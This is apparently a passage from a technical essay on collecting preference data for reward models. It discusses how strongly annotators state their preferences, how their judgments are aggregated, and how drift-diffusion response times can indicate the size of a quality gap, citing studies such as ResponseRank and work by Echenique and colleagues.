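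That condition may be hard to meet. Suppose 83.9% of people prefer response 1, and people say "much better" whenever they perceive a gap larger than $\sigma$. Coding "much better" as 1 or 0 and "slightly better" as 0.75 or 0.25 gives an average label of 0.79, which understates the preference. The instructions are supposed to prevent this, but to follow them, annotators would have to estimate other people's opinions instead of reporting their own.

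*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) trains a reward model to give larger score differences to pairs with stronger preferences. The paper tested this on MultiPref, where four annotators judged each pair of responses and marked their preference as slight or clear. Using the stated strength raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 0.6 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$). Using agreement among the four annotators as the measure of strength instead raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

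The result suggests that other people's choices are a better guide to the size of a gap than one person's description of it, but measuring agreement requires several judgments per pair. The stated strengths had only two levels, and the method could use only the differences between them, so a finer scale might have helped more.

Finer answers also increase the benefit of combining people's judgments with a trained model instead of a simple average. Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes and tried to predict the distribution of their answers from those of a smaller group. With eleven-point answers, a trained model needed about 54% fewer people than a simple average to predict equally well. It needed 44% fewer with five-point answers and almost as many with binary answers.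 The participants reported attitudes instead of making comparisons. The researchers also derived the coarser answers from the eleven-point ones, so people might have answered differently on a real binary scale.

### Response time

People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, so the time they take might indicate the size of the quality gap between the options. The standard account is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates with random fluctuations at an average rate $v$, proportional to the quality gap. The person chooses when the total reaches $b$ or $-b$, where $b$ represents caution. Without the times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry, with choice probability $1/(1+e^{-2bv})$.

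The average total at the moment of choice is $b(2p-1)$. It also equals the drift $v$ multiplied by the average time, so the average time is $b(2p-1)/v$. The average time is 18% shorter than for a tie when people choose correctly in 84% of comparisons, 51% shorter at 98%, and 71% shorter at 99.9%.

Response times should therefore help most with large gaps, where labels are least useful. Widening a gap enough to raise accuracy from 98% to 99.9% barely changes the choices but shortens the average response time by about 40%. A single response time is nearly useless on close pairs because, even for a tie, its standard deviation is 82% of its mean, far larger than an 18% difference.

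Echenique and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same boundary, choices and response times together are enough to recover the population's average preference, even if each person judges only one pair. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a similar idea. It codes the choice as plus or minus one and divides it by the response time, which gives a signal that depends on the strength of the preference.

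Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of how people weigh money against delay with the average of 98 individual estimates. With 5,000 choices, the cosine similarity was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993 to 0.994 without them. Response times reduced the angular error from about 6.5 degrees to 3.6, which is a real improvement, although the estimate from choices alone was already close.

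Results for chatbot responses are less encouraging. In Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, training with response times performed as well as ordinary Bradley-Terry training while using 61% to 83% as much data. But on MultiPref, training with real response times performed poorly, even though they compared times within each annotator's work to allow for differences in speed. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as giving reasons for their choices, obscured how long they spent deciding.

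Reading time could be another problem, since two long answers take longer to compare regardless of the gap between them. A shorter task that asks only for a choice would be a fairer test and would cost little to run. Even experiments that weren't designed to study response times often have usable timestamps, according to *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025).
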